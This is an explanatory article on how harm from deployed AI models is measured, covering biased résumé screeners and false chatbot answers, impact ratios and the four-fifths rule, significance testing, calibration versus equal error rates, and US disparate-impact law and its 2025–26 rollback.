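# Discrimination and wrong answers from deployed AI models: how the harm is measured and why it is hard to test for

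## How a model's output becomes a harm

Employers, hospitals and public agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) models to rank job applicants, estimate risks and answer questions. A *model* is a trained network, a program that has learned from data to turn an input, such as a résumé, into an output, such as a score. *Downstream harm* is harm to people that arises when someone uses that output. For example, a low score harms a qualified applicant only when a recruiter acts on it and the applicant loses the job. Similarly, a chatbot's wrong number harms a patient who takes the wrong dose because of it.

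A tester can find a flaw in a model's output, such as a skewed score or a false sentence, by running the model. To find the harm, somebody has to know who received the output, what they did with it and how things turned out for the person affected. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) applies terms from safety engineering to the steps in between. An *attribute* is an observable property of the system, such as the share of women among the applicants it recommends. A *criterion* sets the range in which the attribute should stay. When the attribute leaves that range, there is a *hazard*, which is a condition that could lead to harm. The *harm* is what people experience as a result.

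### From the model to the person affected

The chain from model to harm has five links: the model, the system around it, a person who uses the output, a decision, and the effect of that decision on someone.

A *system* is the model together with its instructions, data sources, settings, interface and any human reviewers. People seldom use a model on its own, and the other parts of the system affect its output. For example, *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) reports that a model's output changes with its access to web search. Safeguards also differ between systems. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) point out in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* that many of the filters in a company's own chat application may be absent when another firm connects to the same model through a programming interface.

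The *provider* builds and supplies the model or system, and the *deployer* puts it to use. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Mia Hoffmann, 2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives the example of an insurance company whose customer-service chatbot runs on an OpenAI model. OpenAI is the provider (Hoffmann's word is "developer"), the insurer is the deployer, and the insurer's customers are the users. OpenAI is both the provider and the deployer of ChatGPT. The split matters for measurement because the provider knows how the model works, while the deployer knows what happened to the customers.

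Two systems illustrate the chain from output to harm, and each can go wrong at every link. One is a résumé screener that scores several hundred applications against a job description, and a recruiter then reads those above a cut-off. The other is an assistant that answers questions in ordinary language about, for example, how a medicine works or the deadline for appealing against a benefits decision.

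| Link | Résumé screener | Question-answering assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Gives lower scores for a feature that is commoner in one group, such as a gap in employment | Produces a false statement or an invented source |
| System | Works from an outdated job description, or with a cut-off that the employer set too high | Retrieves an old web page, or displays the answer without its source |
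| Person using the output | The recruiter trusts the ranking and never opens the résumés below the line | The user believes the answer and does not check it |
| Decision | The employer interviews only high scorers | The user skips a dose or files an appeal late |
| Effect | A qualified applicant loses the chance of a job | The user, or someone in the user's care, loses health or money |

An assistant's user is often the person harmed, and may eventually notice. A rejected applicant never sees the score, cannot compare it with anyone else's and may not know that a screener was involved. The last row does not show this difference, which affects how one looks for these harms.

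Human review is supposed to catch a model's errors before they cause harm, but it can fail. Hoffmann recounts how a testing organisation, ETS, ran voice-recognition software on recordings of an English test that immigrants to the United Kingdom took for their visas. The software looked for people who sat the test in someone else's place. Over three years it flagged 97% of the recordings, an implausibly high figure. ETS required two members of staff to agree before it declared a result invalid, yet the reviewers still invalidated more than half of the flagged tests. The software's errors led to harm because the reviewers upheld so many of its flags and the British government then cancelled visas and began deportations.

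A poor résumé-screening model can be nearly harmless if a careful recruiter reads every résumé. A system can also hurt people while working exactly as its designers intended. Starbucks used a scheduling algorithm to match staff to predicted store traffic, and in Hoffmann's account it left workers with shifting hours, short notice and unstable pay.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Discrimination takes two forms that call for different evidence. *Disparate treatment* means treating someone worse because they belong to a *protected group*, a group defined by a trait such as race, sex, age or disability on which the law restricts discrimination, as when an employer tells a screener to mark down women. *Disparate impact* means that a rule or tool that appears neutral puts a protected group at a disadvantage, whether or not anyone intended it. Its legal standing in the United States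 is disputed, but the term can still be used to describe a tool's effects on people.

Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply for a job, and the screener has no field for sex but deducts points for any career break longer than a year. If more of the women have taken time out to raise children, 120 men and 84 women might pass. The *selection rate*, the share of a group that gets the favourable decision, is then 60% for men and 42% for women. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives an *impact ratio* of 0.70. Deleting names and pronouns from the résumés would not change that ratio, because the disadvantage comes from the deduction for career breaks.

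The distinction between disparate treatment and disparate impact can blur with a language model. A model that screens whole résumés may score the same work history differently under a different name, though nobody designed it to. The mechanism resembles disparate treatment, but without the human motive that lawyers usually look for.

A disparity at one link in the chain may also disappear by the next, so whether one finds it depends on where one counts. If the employer interviews everyone above the cut-off and hires 12 men and 12 women, the hires are balanced. But the screener still turned away 116 women and 80 men, and some of those women would have done well at interview.

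### A false answer and the harm it does

A *factual error* is a false statement in a model's answer, commonly called a "hallucination" if the model made it up. Weidinger and Isaac (2023) write in *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI* that whether an error leads anyone to believe something false depends on who is using the system and for what.

A model's error rate can fall without reducing the harm it causes, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose an assistant answers 10,000 questions about appeal deadlines and gives a false date in 4% of them, or 400 answers. Half of the people who receive a false date check it against their official letter, and the other 200 believe it. One in twenty of those 200, or ten people, misses the deadline as a result. The provider then improves the model and halves the error rate, but the answers also sound so assured that nobody checks them.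 All 200 people who now receive a false date believe it, and ten again miss the deadline. An accuracy test would show a large improvement, although the number of people harmed is the same.

The harm from a wrong answer depends on how many people receive it as well as on whether they believe it. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) tested chatbot models on scenarios about adolescents' mental health. For suicide attempts that led to injury, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol and Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5 each fell below the standard of a good response 12.5% of the time. But the researchers put ChatGPT's share of this use at 59% and Claude's at 3%. After they weighted the failures by reach, severity and how far the responses fell short, the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as large for the OpenAI model. This burden is an index based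 on assumed usage, not a count of observed injuries.

### Three layers of evaluation

If harm depends on so much besides the model, tests have to examine those other factors too. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) presents the best-known scheme for this. It divides evaluation into three layers, each of which takes in more context than the last.

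*Capability* evaluation examines the technical parts in isolation: the outputs, the training data and the filters. For the assistant, this means measuring how often it makes factual errors. For the screener, it might mean comparing the scores it gives to similar résumés.

*Human interaction* evaluation studies people as they use the system to find out whether they believe its false answers, whether recruiters overrule bad scores, and whether the system works as well for one group of users as for another. Whether an output is safe can depend on who the user is. Advice on fasting that suits one reader may endanger another who has diabetes. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) criticizes most existing tests for overlooking this.

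*Systemic impact* evaluation examines the institutions, markets and environment around the system, where some effects appear only at scale. If most employers in a trade license the same faulty screener, an applicant may be rejected throughout the trade instead of by a single employer. False answers raise the concern that the public will lose trust in shared sources of information, though that trust also depends on whether a society has institutions that check facts.

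The layers blend into one another, and testers can work on all three at once. But Weidinger and Isaac consider model developers best placed to test capability, application developers and public authorities to test human interaction, and a wider public to assess systemic effects. For example, the provider of a hiring model can run thousands of test questions before selling it, but only the employer can watch how its recruiters use the scores.

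The DeepMind team surveyed the evaluations it knew of, up to 10 October 2023, that had been applied to generative systems, which produce new text, images or sound. Weidinger and Isaac reported that 85.6% of these evaluated capability, the first layer, while 9.1% evaluated human interaction and 5.3% systemic impact. *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by much the same team, covered more than 200 evaluations up to December 2023 and found the same imbalance.

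Those percentages are three years old. The closest newer counts use different categories, so they can't update those figures, but they show a similar pattern. Of the 210 safety benchmarks (standard tests with a fixed scoring method) that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 68% relied on isolated, single-turn exchanges and 89% on fixed data. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) covers 40 benchmarks for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Only five ran in containerised or live settings, and benchmark results were not validated against incidents from real deployments. Medicine may be somewhat ahead. In *Large language models in healthcare*, a review of 78 studies, 67% used only benchmarks or past records, 22% simulated a clinical workflow and 11% described use in real care.

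Counts of published tests favor benchmarks over employers' internal checks, which usually go unpublished, so some work that appears neglected may exist. Still, the published research does little to connect a model's output to the resulting harm. Rismani and colleagues examined 791 measures of fairness, privacy, trust and similar qualities, from papers gathered mostly up to August 2023. They found no case in which researchers had traced a measurement of one component to a harm that users experienced.

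Providers publish little detail even on the first layer. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) scored the detail of reporting on bias, privacy and other social effects from 0 to 3. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluators' reports averaged 2.64. Developers' reporting on bias had also declined over time.

### What recorded incidents show

Hoffmann worked backwards from harms that had already happened, using the AI Incident Database, a non-profit collection of more than 1,200 incidents and near misses. An earlier CSET project had studied over 200 of these in depth, looking in each for a "chain of harm", a direct link from the system's behaviour to the harm. Hoffmann derived six mechanisms of harm from the patterns in these incidents, then checked them on a random sample of 200 incidents.

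Three of the mechanisms involve intent: systems designed to do harm, misuse of ordinary systems, and attacks on them. The screener and the assistant fall under the other three. *AI failures* are errors, malfunctions and biased outputs, and they contributed to 89 of the 200 sampled incidents, more than any other mechanism. *Failures of human oversight* include the English-test case. *Integration harm* comes from using a working system in the wrong setting, as with the Starbucks scheduler.

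Hoffmann concludes that the risk of harm has so far correlated "only weakly" with model capabilities. Many of the cases involve narrow, unsophisticated tools. In Arkansas, an algorithm that allotted hours of home care to disabled people miscalculated the entitlement of more than 19% of beneficiaries, and neither the agency nor the vendor noticed until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software. In Chicago, a system that listens for gunshots roughly doubled the number of police dispatches to suspected gunfire, to about 70 a day, and officers became slower to reach emergency calls.

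The word "correlates" overstates Hoffmann's finding, which is a judgement from reviewed cases and not a calculated coefficient. The cases come from press reports, which favour striking events over routine ones. Simple tools have also been in use for longer, often by public agencies that make decisions about thousands of people, so they have had more opportunity to cause recorded harm. The cases establish that a crude system can do serious damage, but not that a more capable model is safer or that future models will follow the same pattern. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion from studying conversations, finding that models with similar capability scores can behave differently enough to produce different outcomes for their users. Some researchers go further and dispute that safety is a property of the model at all.

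Measurement usually begins with decisions, because they leave the clearest records. An employer can count who applied and who got through, and compare the groups. Often, though, nobody has recorded the applicants' race or learned how the rejected ones would have performed, so analysts must estimate both. Language models can be tested more directly. A tester can change only the name on a résumé and compare the two scores, or check a sample of answers against *ground truth*, the correct answers. Experiments with recruiters and users then test what people do with the output. Tests before release miss a good deal, so audits, monitoring and incident reports are needed afterwards. The last and hardest step is to show that the model caused the harm, which requires a *baseline*, an estimate of what would have happened without it.

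## Measuring disparate impact in hiring, lending and other decisions

To check a tool for disparate impact, an analyst compares the selection rates of different groups. The arithmetic is simple, but the same records can show a large disparity or little to none, depending on what the analyst chooses to count.

### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 400 from group B apply for nursing jobs at a hospital. A résumé screener advances 200 people from group A and 60 from group B to a recruiter. The selection rates are 20% and 15%, and the impact ratio is 15 ÷ 20, or 0.75. With more than two groups, the analyst divides each group's rate by the highest rate.

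Under the *four-fifths rule*, a ratio below 0.80 counts as evidence of disparate impact. US agencies adopted the rule in 1978 as a rough guide to which hiring tests to examine more closely. The hospital's screener falls below this threshold, but the ratio does not show why group B did worse or whether the hospital had a good reason for the difference.

Before calculating anything, the analyst had to define the decision, the applicant pool and the groups to compare. The decision here is whether an application reaches the recruiter. Interviews and job offers are later decisions with their own selection rates.

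The choice of applicant pool can change the result greatly. Suppose that 50 of the applicants in group A and 100 in group B lack the nursing licence that the law requires, and that the screener advanced none of them. Without these people, the rates are 200 out of 950 and 60 out of 300, and the ratio rises to 0.95. Leaving them out makes sense because the hospital could not lawfully hire them. But if the hospital merely preferred applicants with some optional certificate, leaving out those who lack it would hide the effect of that preference, which the analyst is trying to measure.

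A tool may pass when the analyst compares women with men and Black applicants with white ones, yet fail for Black women. Narrow groups like this have fewer members, so their rates are less reliable. Employers also often have no record of who belongs to which group. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) voted in December 2026 to stop collecting such data on companies' workforces (Hsu, 2026, *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*).

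Lenders can compute the same ratio from loan approvals. If a bank approves 90% of group A and 81% of group B, the ratio is 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.80. But the bank has refused 10% of group A and 19% of group B, so applicants from group B are nearly twice as likely to be refused. Because the rule compares approval rates, it can miss large differences in refusal rates when most applicants are approved. Interest rates need another measure, such as the gap between the groups' averages, because they are amounts rather than yes-or-no decisions.

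The ratio also depends on where the employer sets the cut-off. For example, suppose both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, but group B's average is a quarter of a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) lower. With the same model and applicants, the ratio is 0.90 if the cut-off admits 80% of group A, 0.80 if it admits half, and 0.63 if it admits a tenth. A provider who tests a screener at a generous cut-off may therefore report a higher ratio than an employer who interviews only the top few will get.

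### Testing for chance

Even a perfectly even-handed process produces unequal rates from time to time, much as a fair coin seldom lands heads exactly half the time. A significance test estimates how often chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one observed. The usual version for two selection rates divides the gap by its standard error, the amount by which it would typically vary from one set of applicants to the next:

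z = (rate A − rate B) ÷ √[ p(1 − p)(1/n_A + 1/n_B) ]

Here p is the selection rate for both groups combined, and n_A and n_B are the numbers of applicants in each group. At the hospital, 260 of 1,400 applicants advanced, so p is 18.6%. The standard error is 2.3 percentage points and the gap is 5 points, so z is about 2.2. If both groups had the same underlying chance of advancing, a gap at least this large in either direction would appear about 3% of the time. Analysts commonly treat a z above 1.96, which corresponds to 5%, as statistically significant.

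Now suppose the hospital has only a tenth as many applicants, and the screener advances 20 of 100 from group A and 6 of 40 from group B. The ratio is still 0.75, but z falls to about 0.7, and chance alone would produce such a gap about half the time. If the screener had advanced one more person from group B, the ratio would have been 0.88 and the tool would have passed. (With counts this small, analysts often prefer Fisher's exact test, which calculates the probabilities directly instead of relying on the approximation behind z.)

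The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.58 to 0.98 for the large hospital and from about 0.33 to 1.73 for the small one. The small hospital's data are consistent with a screener that heavily favours either group, so the lack of a significant result does not rule out disparate impact. An employer needs roughly 900 applicants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap between selection rates of 20% and 15%.

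Very large samples cause the opposite problem. If a job site advances 50% of 50,000 people from one group and 49% of 50,000 from another, z is about 3.2, although the impact ratio is 0.98. The gap is almost certainly real but small. The ratio measures the size of the gap and the test measures how easily chance could explain it, so an analyst needs both. The 1978 rules therefore allowed agencies to discount a low ratio based on small numbers, and to act on a ratio above 0.80 if the difference was significant both statistically and in practice.

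### When pooling misleads

An employer with many vacancies may pool applicants across jobs, which can create a disparity that exists in none of the jobs. For example, suppose the same 1,400 people apply for two jobs. The employer advances 25% of applicants for job X and 5% for job Y, with no difference between groups.

| | Group A: applied | Group A: advanced | Group B: applied | Group B: advanced | Impact ratio |
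|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job X | 800 | 200 (25%) | 100 | 25 (25%) | 1.00 |
| Job Y | 200 | 10 (5%) | 300 | 15 (5%) | 1.00 |
| Both jobs | 1,000 | 210 (21%) | 400 | 40 (10%) | 0.48 |

Group B's pooled rate is lower because three-quarters of its members applied for the job that is harder to get. A significance test on the pooled figures does not reveal this. It gives a z of about 4.9 because the gap is real, even though its apparent cause is not the actual one.

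Pooling can also hide a disparity. Suppose job X advances 50 of 100 applicants from group A and 140 of 400 from group B, while job Y advances 100 of 400 from group A and 10 of 100 from group B. The ratio of group B's selection rate to group A's is 0.70 for job X and 0.40 for job Y. Yet each group has 150 successes out of 500 applicants overall, so the pooled ratio is 1. Statisticians call this effect Simpson's paradox.

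The ratios for each job are the right measure of the screener if applicants chose the jobs themselves. When the process being judged also affects who applies for which job, the pooled ratio is the right measure. For example, if the employer's software shows advertisements for job X mainly to group A, that steering contributes to group B's disadvantage, but the ratios for each job don't capture it. When there are many jobs with only a few applicants each, an analyst can estimate how many people from group B would have advanced in each job at equal rates, and then add up the shortfalls. This uses all the data while still comparing applicants only within the same job.

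### A comparison on real applications

In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025) calculated impact ratios for roughly 10,000 real candidate-job pairings from 2023 and 2024. The researchers all work for Eightfold.ai, which sells hiring software. They compared the company's production model, Match Score, with nine general-purpose language models.

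The researchers removed names, locations and other personal details from the résumés and gave every model the same text. They also instructed the language models not to judge candidates on protected traits. Each model scored how well each candidate fitted the job, and the researchers counted a score at or above that model's median as a selection. They compared the selections with the candidates' self-declared race and sex, which no model had been given.

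The table gives results for Match Score and four of the language models. Candidates counted as successful if they got an on-site interview, an offer or a job. Ranking accuracy is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen successful candidate above a randomly chosen unsuccessful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Model | Ranking accuracy | Lowest ratio by sex | Lowest ratio by race | Lowest ratio by race and sex together |
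|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match Score | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| o3-mini | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.62 |

All nine language models had a ratio below 0.80 for at least one combination of race and sex, and only DeepSeek R1 stayed above 0.80 for race alone. GPT-4o treated men and women almost identically but had a racial ratio of 0.77, so an audit of sex alone would have missed the racial gap. The models received no names, so the gaps must come from the rest of the résumé, such as schools, employers and job titles.

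The size of the gaps is less certain than it looks in the table. With 95% margins, the racial ratios range from about 0.70 to 0.85 for GPT-4o and from 0.77 to 0.85 for DeepSeek R1, so either model could be above or below the line. The ratio also depends on which groups are compared. GPT-4o's ratio of 0.77 compares Native American candidates, whom it selected least often (59.3%), with Asian candidates, whom it selected most often (76.6%). Comparing only Black candidates (65.9%) with white candidates (68.5%) gives a ratio of 0.96, which is close to parity.

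The models also selected different shares of candidates. A cut-off at the median should select about half, but GPT-4o selected 68% of the women and Llama 4 Maverick 52%, presumably because many candidates had identical scores at the median. Selecting more candidates tends to bring ratios closer to 1, so the comparison tends to favor the models that selected more. The ratios also pool candidates from many industries and roles, so part of a gap may reflect which jobs each group applied for.

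Eightfold has a commercial interest in Match Score performing better. The comparison also favoured Match Score because the company had trained it on hiring data, while the language models worked from a prompt alone. If the employers saw Match Score's ratings before they chose whom to interview, their choices would also agree with those ratings more often. Newer language models have since replaced the ones in the study. The study is stronger evidence that deleting names does not guarantee equal selection rates than that employers should buy Match Score.

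### Equal error rates and calibration

A selection rate doesn't measure whether the people selected were suitable. If more members of one group can do the job, a perfect screener will select more of them. Researchers have therefore proposed measures that compare predictions with what later happened.

One way to measure disparate impact is to compare a tool's *error rates* across groups. The *false positive rate* is the share of people without an outcome whom the tool flagged as likely to have it. The *false negative rate* is the share of people with the outcome whom the tool did not flag. A tool has *equal error rates* if each rate is the same in every group. For a résumé screener, where the outcome is doing the job well, a false negative is a capable applicant whom the tool rejects.

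Another measure is *calibration*. A tool is calibrated across groups if people with the same score have the same chance of the outcome, whichever group they belong to. For example, among applicants who score 7, the share who turn out to be good at the job should be the same for men and women.

Both measures require data on outcomes as well as decisions, and employers rarely learn how the people they reject would have performed. The best-known dispute over these measures is about COMPAS, a commercial tool that courts in parts of the United States use to score how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their records in the two years after being scored. Among people who had not reoffended, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. Northpointe,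 the company that made the tool, replied that a given score was about equally predictive for both groups.

Both sides had described the tool correctly. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan notes in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025) that COMPAS satisfies other criteria, such as calibration, that can be incompatible with equal error rates. These criteria conflict when the groups differ in their *base rate*, the share of people who have the outcome. In the Broward data, about 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, as far as arrest records can show.

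### Why the two measures conflict

In a hypothetical example, two groups have 100 people each. In group 1, 50 will reoffend, and in group 2, 30 will. A tool labels each person high or low risk. It is calibrated because, in both groups, 60% of people labeled high risk reoffend, as do 20% of those labeled low risk.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| High label: reoffend / do not | 45 / 30 | 15 / 10 |
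| Low label: reoffend / do not | 5 / 20 | 15 / 60 |
| False positive rate | 30 of 50 (60%) | 10 of 70 (14%) |
| False negative rate | 5 of 50 (10%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |

The labels mean the same thing in both groups, yet a person in group 1 who will not reoffend is about four times as likely to be labeled high as such a person in group 2. Group 1 has a higher base rate of reoffending, so the tool has to put more people from that group in the high category, and some of them will not reoffend.

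Suppose the designers instead set both error rates at 20% for each group. In group 1 the tool correctly flags 40 people and wrongly flags 10, so 80% of those flagged reoffend. In group 2 it correctly flags 24 and wrongly flags 14, so only 63% do. A judge should therefore take a "high risk" label more seriously for someone in group 1 than in group 2, even though the error rates match.

Alexandra Chouldechova put the relationship into a formula in 2017. Let p be the base rate, FNR the false negative rate, and PPV (the positive predictive value) the share of flagged people who have the outcome. Out of every N people, the tool correctly flags N × p × (1 − FNR). For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the N × (1 − p) people without the outcome gives the false positive rate:

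FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

For group 1 in the table, the false positive rate is 1 × 0.667 × 0.9, or 60%. If two groups have the same PPV and the same false negative rate but different base rates, only the first term differs, so their false positive rates must differ. This is true of any tool that makes mistakes, however well it is engineered.

Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for tools that give each person a probability instead of a label. If the probabilities are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate p. Let x be the average score of people who have the outcome and y the average score of people who do not. Then:

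px + (1 − p)y = p

If a tool's scores are calibrated, the average score in each group equals the group's base rate, p, which is the share of its members who have the outcome. This means that px + (1 − p)y = p, where x is the average score of people who have the outcome and y is the average score of people who don't. The counterpart of equal error rates is that x and y are each the same in both groups. If the base rates differ, the same x and y must satisfy the equation for two values of p, which is possible only if x = 1 and y = 0. The tool then gives a score of 1 to everyone who has the outcome and 0 to everyone else. Calibration and equal error rates are therefore compatible only when prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal.

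People have reason to care about different measures, and the proofs do not show which is best. A defendant who would never have reoffended has most reason to care about the false positive rate, while a judge who relies on the scores needs to know that a given score indicates the same risk for everyone. The proofs also do not excuse every disparity, because a tool can have both poor calibration and unequal error rates, and better data may reduce both. Analysts should report all the measures, along with the base rates, because a provider can usually find one that makes its product look fair.

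### The legal test in the United States

The legal idea behind the impact ratio comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power required a high-school diploma and passing scores on aptitude tests for its better jobs. These requirements excluded far more Black than white workers, and the company could not show that they were related to job performance. The Supreme Court held that Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against job discrimination, can prohibit such requirements even if the employer did not intend to discriminate.

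Four federal agencies issued working rules on disparate impact in the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which contain the four-fifths rule. OFCCP's *Rescission of Executive Order 11246 Implementing Regulations* (2026), from the Labor Department office that oversees federal contractors, summarises the guidelines' requirements. Employers had to keep records for analysing selections by race, sex and ethnic group. If a test had an adverse impact, the employer had to validate it by gathering evidence that it measures or predicts something relevant to the job.

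Congress wrote the disparate impact test into Title VII in 1991. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) describes how the burden of proof shifts between applicant and employer. The applicant must show that a particular selection procedure causes a disparate impact. The employer must then prove that the procedure is related to the job and consistent with *business necessity*. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by identifying a *less discriminatory alternative* that would serve the employer equally well but that the employer refuses to adopt.

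For the screener that deducted points for career breaks, the impact ratio of 0.70 would support the applicant's case. The employer might respond with data showing that people who score higher do better work. The applicant's expert could then rescore the same résumés without the deduction. If the new scores predict performance just as well and the ratio rises to 0.95, the employer has little reason to reject this alternative. Even if the employer's final hires were balanced, the applicant could still have a case, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) that fair overall results do not excuse a discriminatory step in the hiring process.

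### Federal policy since 2025

On April 23, 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed agencies to eliminate disparate impact from guidance, regulation and enforcement, as NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* describes. The order's stated reason was that disparate-impact liability creates "a near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever groups have different outcomes, and so pushes employers to hire by race to avoid lawsuits.

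An executive order cannot change what a statute requires, but it can change what agencies do. The EEOC announced in September 2025 that it would end investigations of disparate-impact complaints, according to a letter from Representative Bobby Scott. In December the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money. In January 2026 the housing department proposed to delete its regulations on the subject, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*. ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reports that the Education Department rescinded its rule in July.

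For almost fifty years, the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act referred to an "effects test", another name for disparate impact. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has changed the regulation to state that the Act does not provide for such a test, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026). The change took effect on July 21, 2026. The advocacy groups and companies that sued did not ask the court to suspend it during the case, and Consumer Finance Monitor expects written arguments to run into January 2027.

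The most important step for hiring came in June 2026, when the Justice Department published an opinion that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines were unconstitutional because they pressed employers to discriminate by race. Under the opinion, an employer need only show that a practice is reasonable, is useful or serves a valid business purpose. Applicants would have to offer an equally effective alternative and prove that the specific practice directly caused the unequal outcomes. Only arbitrary practices with "no plausible job-relatedness" could create liability, in language quoted by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell.

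Former leaders of the federal equal-employment agencies rejected this reasoning. According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, they replied that the Supreme Court has long enforced the law's bans on disparate treatment and disparate impact together, and that the opinion relies on a concurrence by Justice Antonin Scalia that no other justice joined. The opinion binds only the EEOC, as Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* points out, and is neither a court ruling nor a change in the statute.

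Federal agencies are withdrawing the 1978 Guidelines. The federal personnel office dropped its references to them on July 31, 2026, and the Labor Department rescinded its copy effective October 26. The EEOC planned a final rescission of its interpretive sections for November, effective January 2027, and sent the proposal to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. This would remove the standard method for proving business necessity and the agencies' endorsement of the four-fifths rule. The 1991 statute would remain, and courts may continue to find the old methods persuasive.

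Applicants can therefore still sue, as the plaintiffs in *Mobley v. Workday* have done over screening software, and states can enforce their own laws. Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit* (2026) reports that New York and New Jersey recently adopted protections against disparate impact. New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools.

The calculations do not depend on the legal theory. The law firm Ogletree Deakins describes adverse-impact analysis as a statistical method for comparing outcomes, and lawyers can also use the results as evidence of intentional discrimination. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the DOJ opinion complicates employers' decision whether to keep testing. National Law Review advises them to continue, but through their lawyers so that the analysis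 stays privileged. If employers follow that advice, more of the evidence about hiring tools will be hidden from applicants and researchers.

### Narayanan's objection

Narayanan, who co-wrote a standard textbook on fairness in machine learning, has come to think that these statistical properties of an algorithm have "at best a nebulous relationship" with what happens to people. On this view, calling an algorithm fair or unfair is a category error, because justice depends on the whole institution that uses it.

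Even if ProPublica had found no racial disparity in COMPAS's error rates, people could still object to jailing defendants for crimes they have not committed, or to scores that a defendant can't understand or challenge.

Narayanan argues that attention to bias in hiring tools has distracted from whether the tools work. Vendors advertise that their tools have passed bias audits, but Narayanan knows of no vendor that has allowed an independent audit of whether its scores predict job performance. When journalists tested Retorio, a tool that rates applicants from video, they got a much higher score by adding a bookshelf to the background of the same video. A tool that chose applicants by lottery would pass every bias audit of this kind, because over many applicants its impact ratio would be close to 1 and its error rates would be equal across groups. It would still be useless to the employer and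 insulting to the people who spent an hour on it.

Narayanan would replace the search for fair algorithms with the study of "algorithmic bureaucracies", using social science methods to find out how an organisation's decisions affect people. In his view, procedures matter as much as predictions. He cites systems that automatically accuse people of welfare fraud as an example of harm from flawed data and the lack of any chance to appeal. In the Netherlands, such accusations led to a scandal that brought down the government in 2021.

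The objection is convincing when someone treats a good ratio as proof that a system is safe, but weaker when someone uses a bad ratio as a warning. Narayanan's own textbook describes fairness measures as diagnostics that may reveal a discriminatory system, and says designers should not treat them as targets to satisfy. The measures have sometimes worked as diagnostics. Amazon abandoned a résumé screener after finding that it was biased against women, and British police changed a risk tool over concerns that it disproportionately flagged people from poorer neighbourhoods. Narayanan cites both cases and credits campaigners for algorithmic fairness with creating the pressure behind such changes.

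A selection rate also reflects real outcomes more closely than the objection implies, as long as the analyst counts decisions and not just scores. If a hospital's screening tool rejects 340 of 400 applicants from group B, those 340 people have lost a chance at a job, whatever else is wrong with the hospital's hiring. The Title VII test also goes beyond the ratio, because once an applicant has shown a disparity, the employer has to show that the tool is related to the job. Narayanan finds this evidence missing from vendors' audits.

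However, that question arises in law only when a disparity exists, so it never arises for a worthless tool that rejects every group at the same rate. Narayanan observes that automated personality tests and one-way video interviews are most common in low-paid work such as retail and call centres, while the engineers who build them seldom face them. An impact ratio compares applicants for the same employer's jobs, so it cannot measure this heavier burden on applicants for low-paid work.

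## Measuring when group membership or the true outcome is not recorded

Deployers often lack the records needed to compare selection rates or error rates across groups. Analysts can estimate the missing data, but a careless estimate can hide or exaggerate a real disparity.

### Why group membership is often missing

US law forbids lenders to discriminate by race, but it also forbids most of them to require applicants to state their race. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018) explain in *Fairness Under Unawareness* that companies offering credit cards or car loans may only invite applicants to state it, as a check on compliance. Mortgage lenders, however, must collect and report it.

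Employers in the United States generally may not ask about a disability before making a job offer. They may ask about age, but many don't, because a rejected applicant could cite the question as evidence of discrimination. Missing ages are one of the difficulties in *Mobley v. Workday*. Even when employers do ask, some applicants decline to answer. If the screener selects those people at a different rate from the rest, an impact ratio based only on the people who answered will be wrong.

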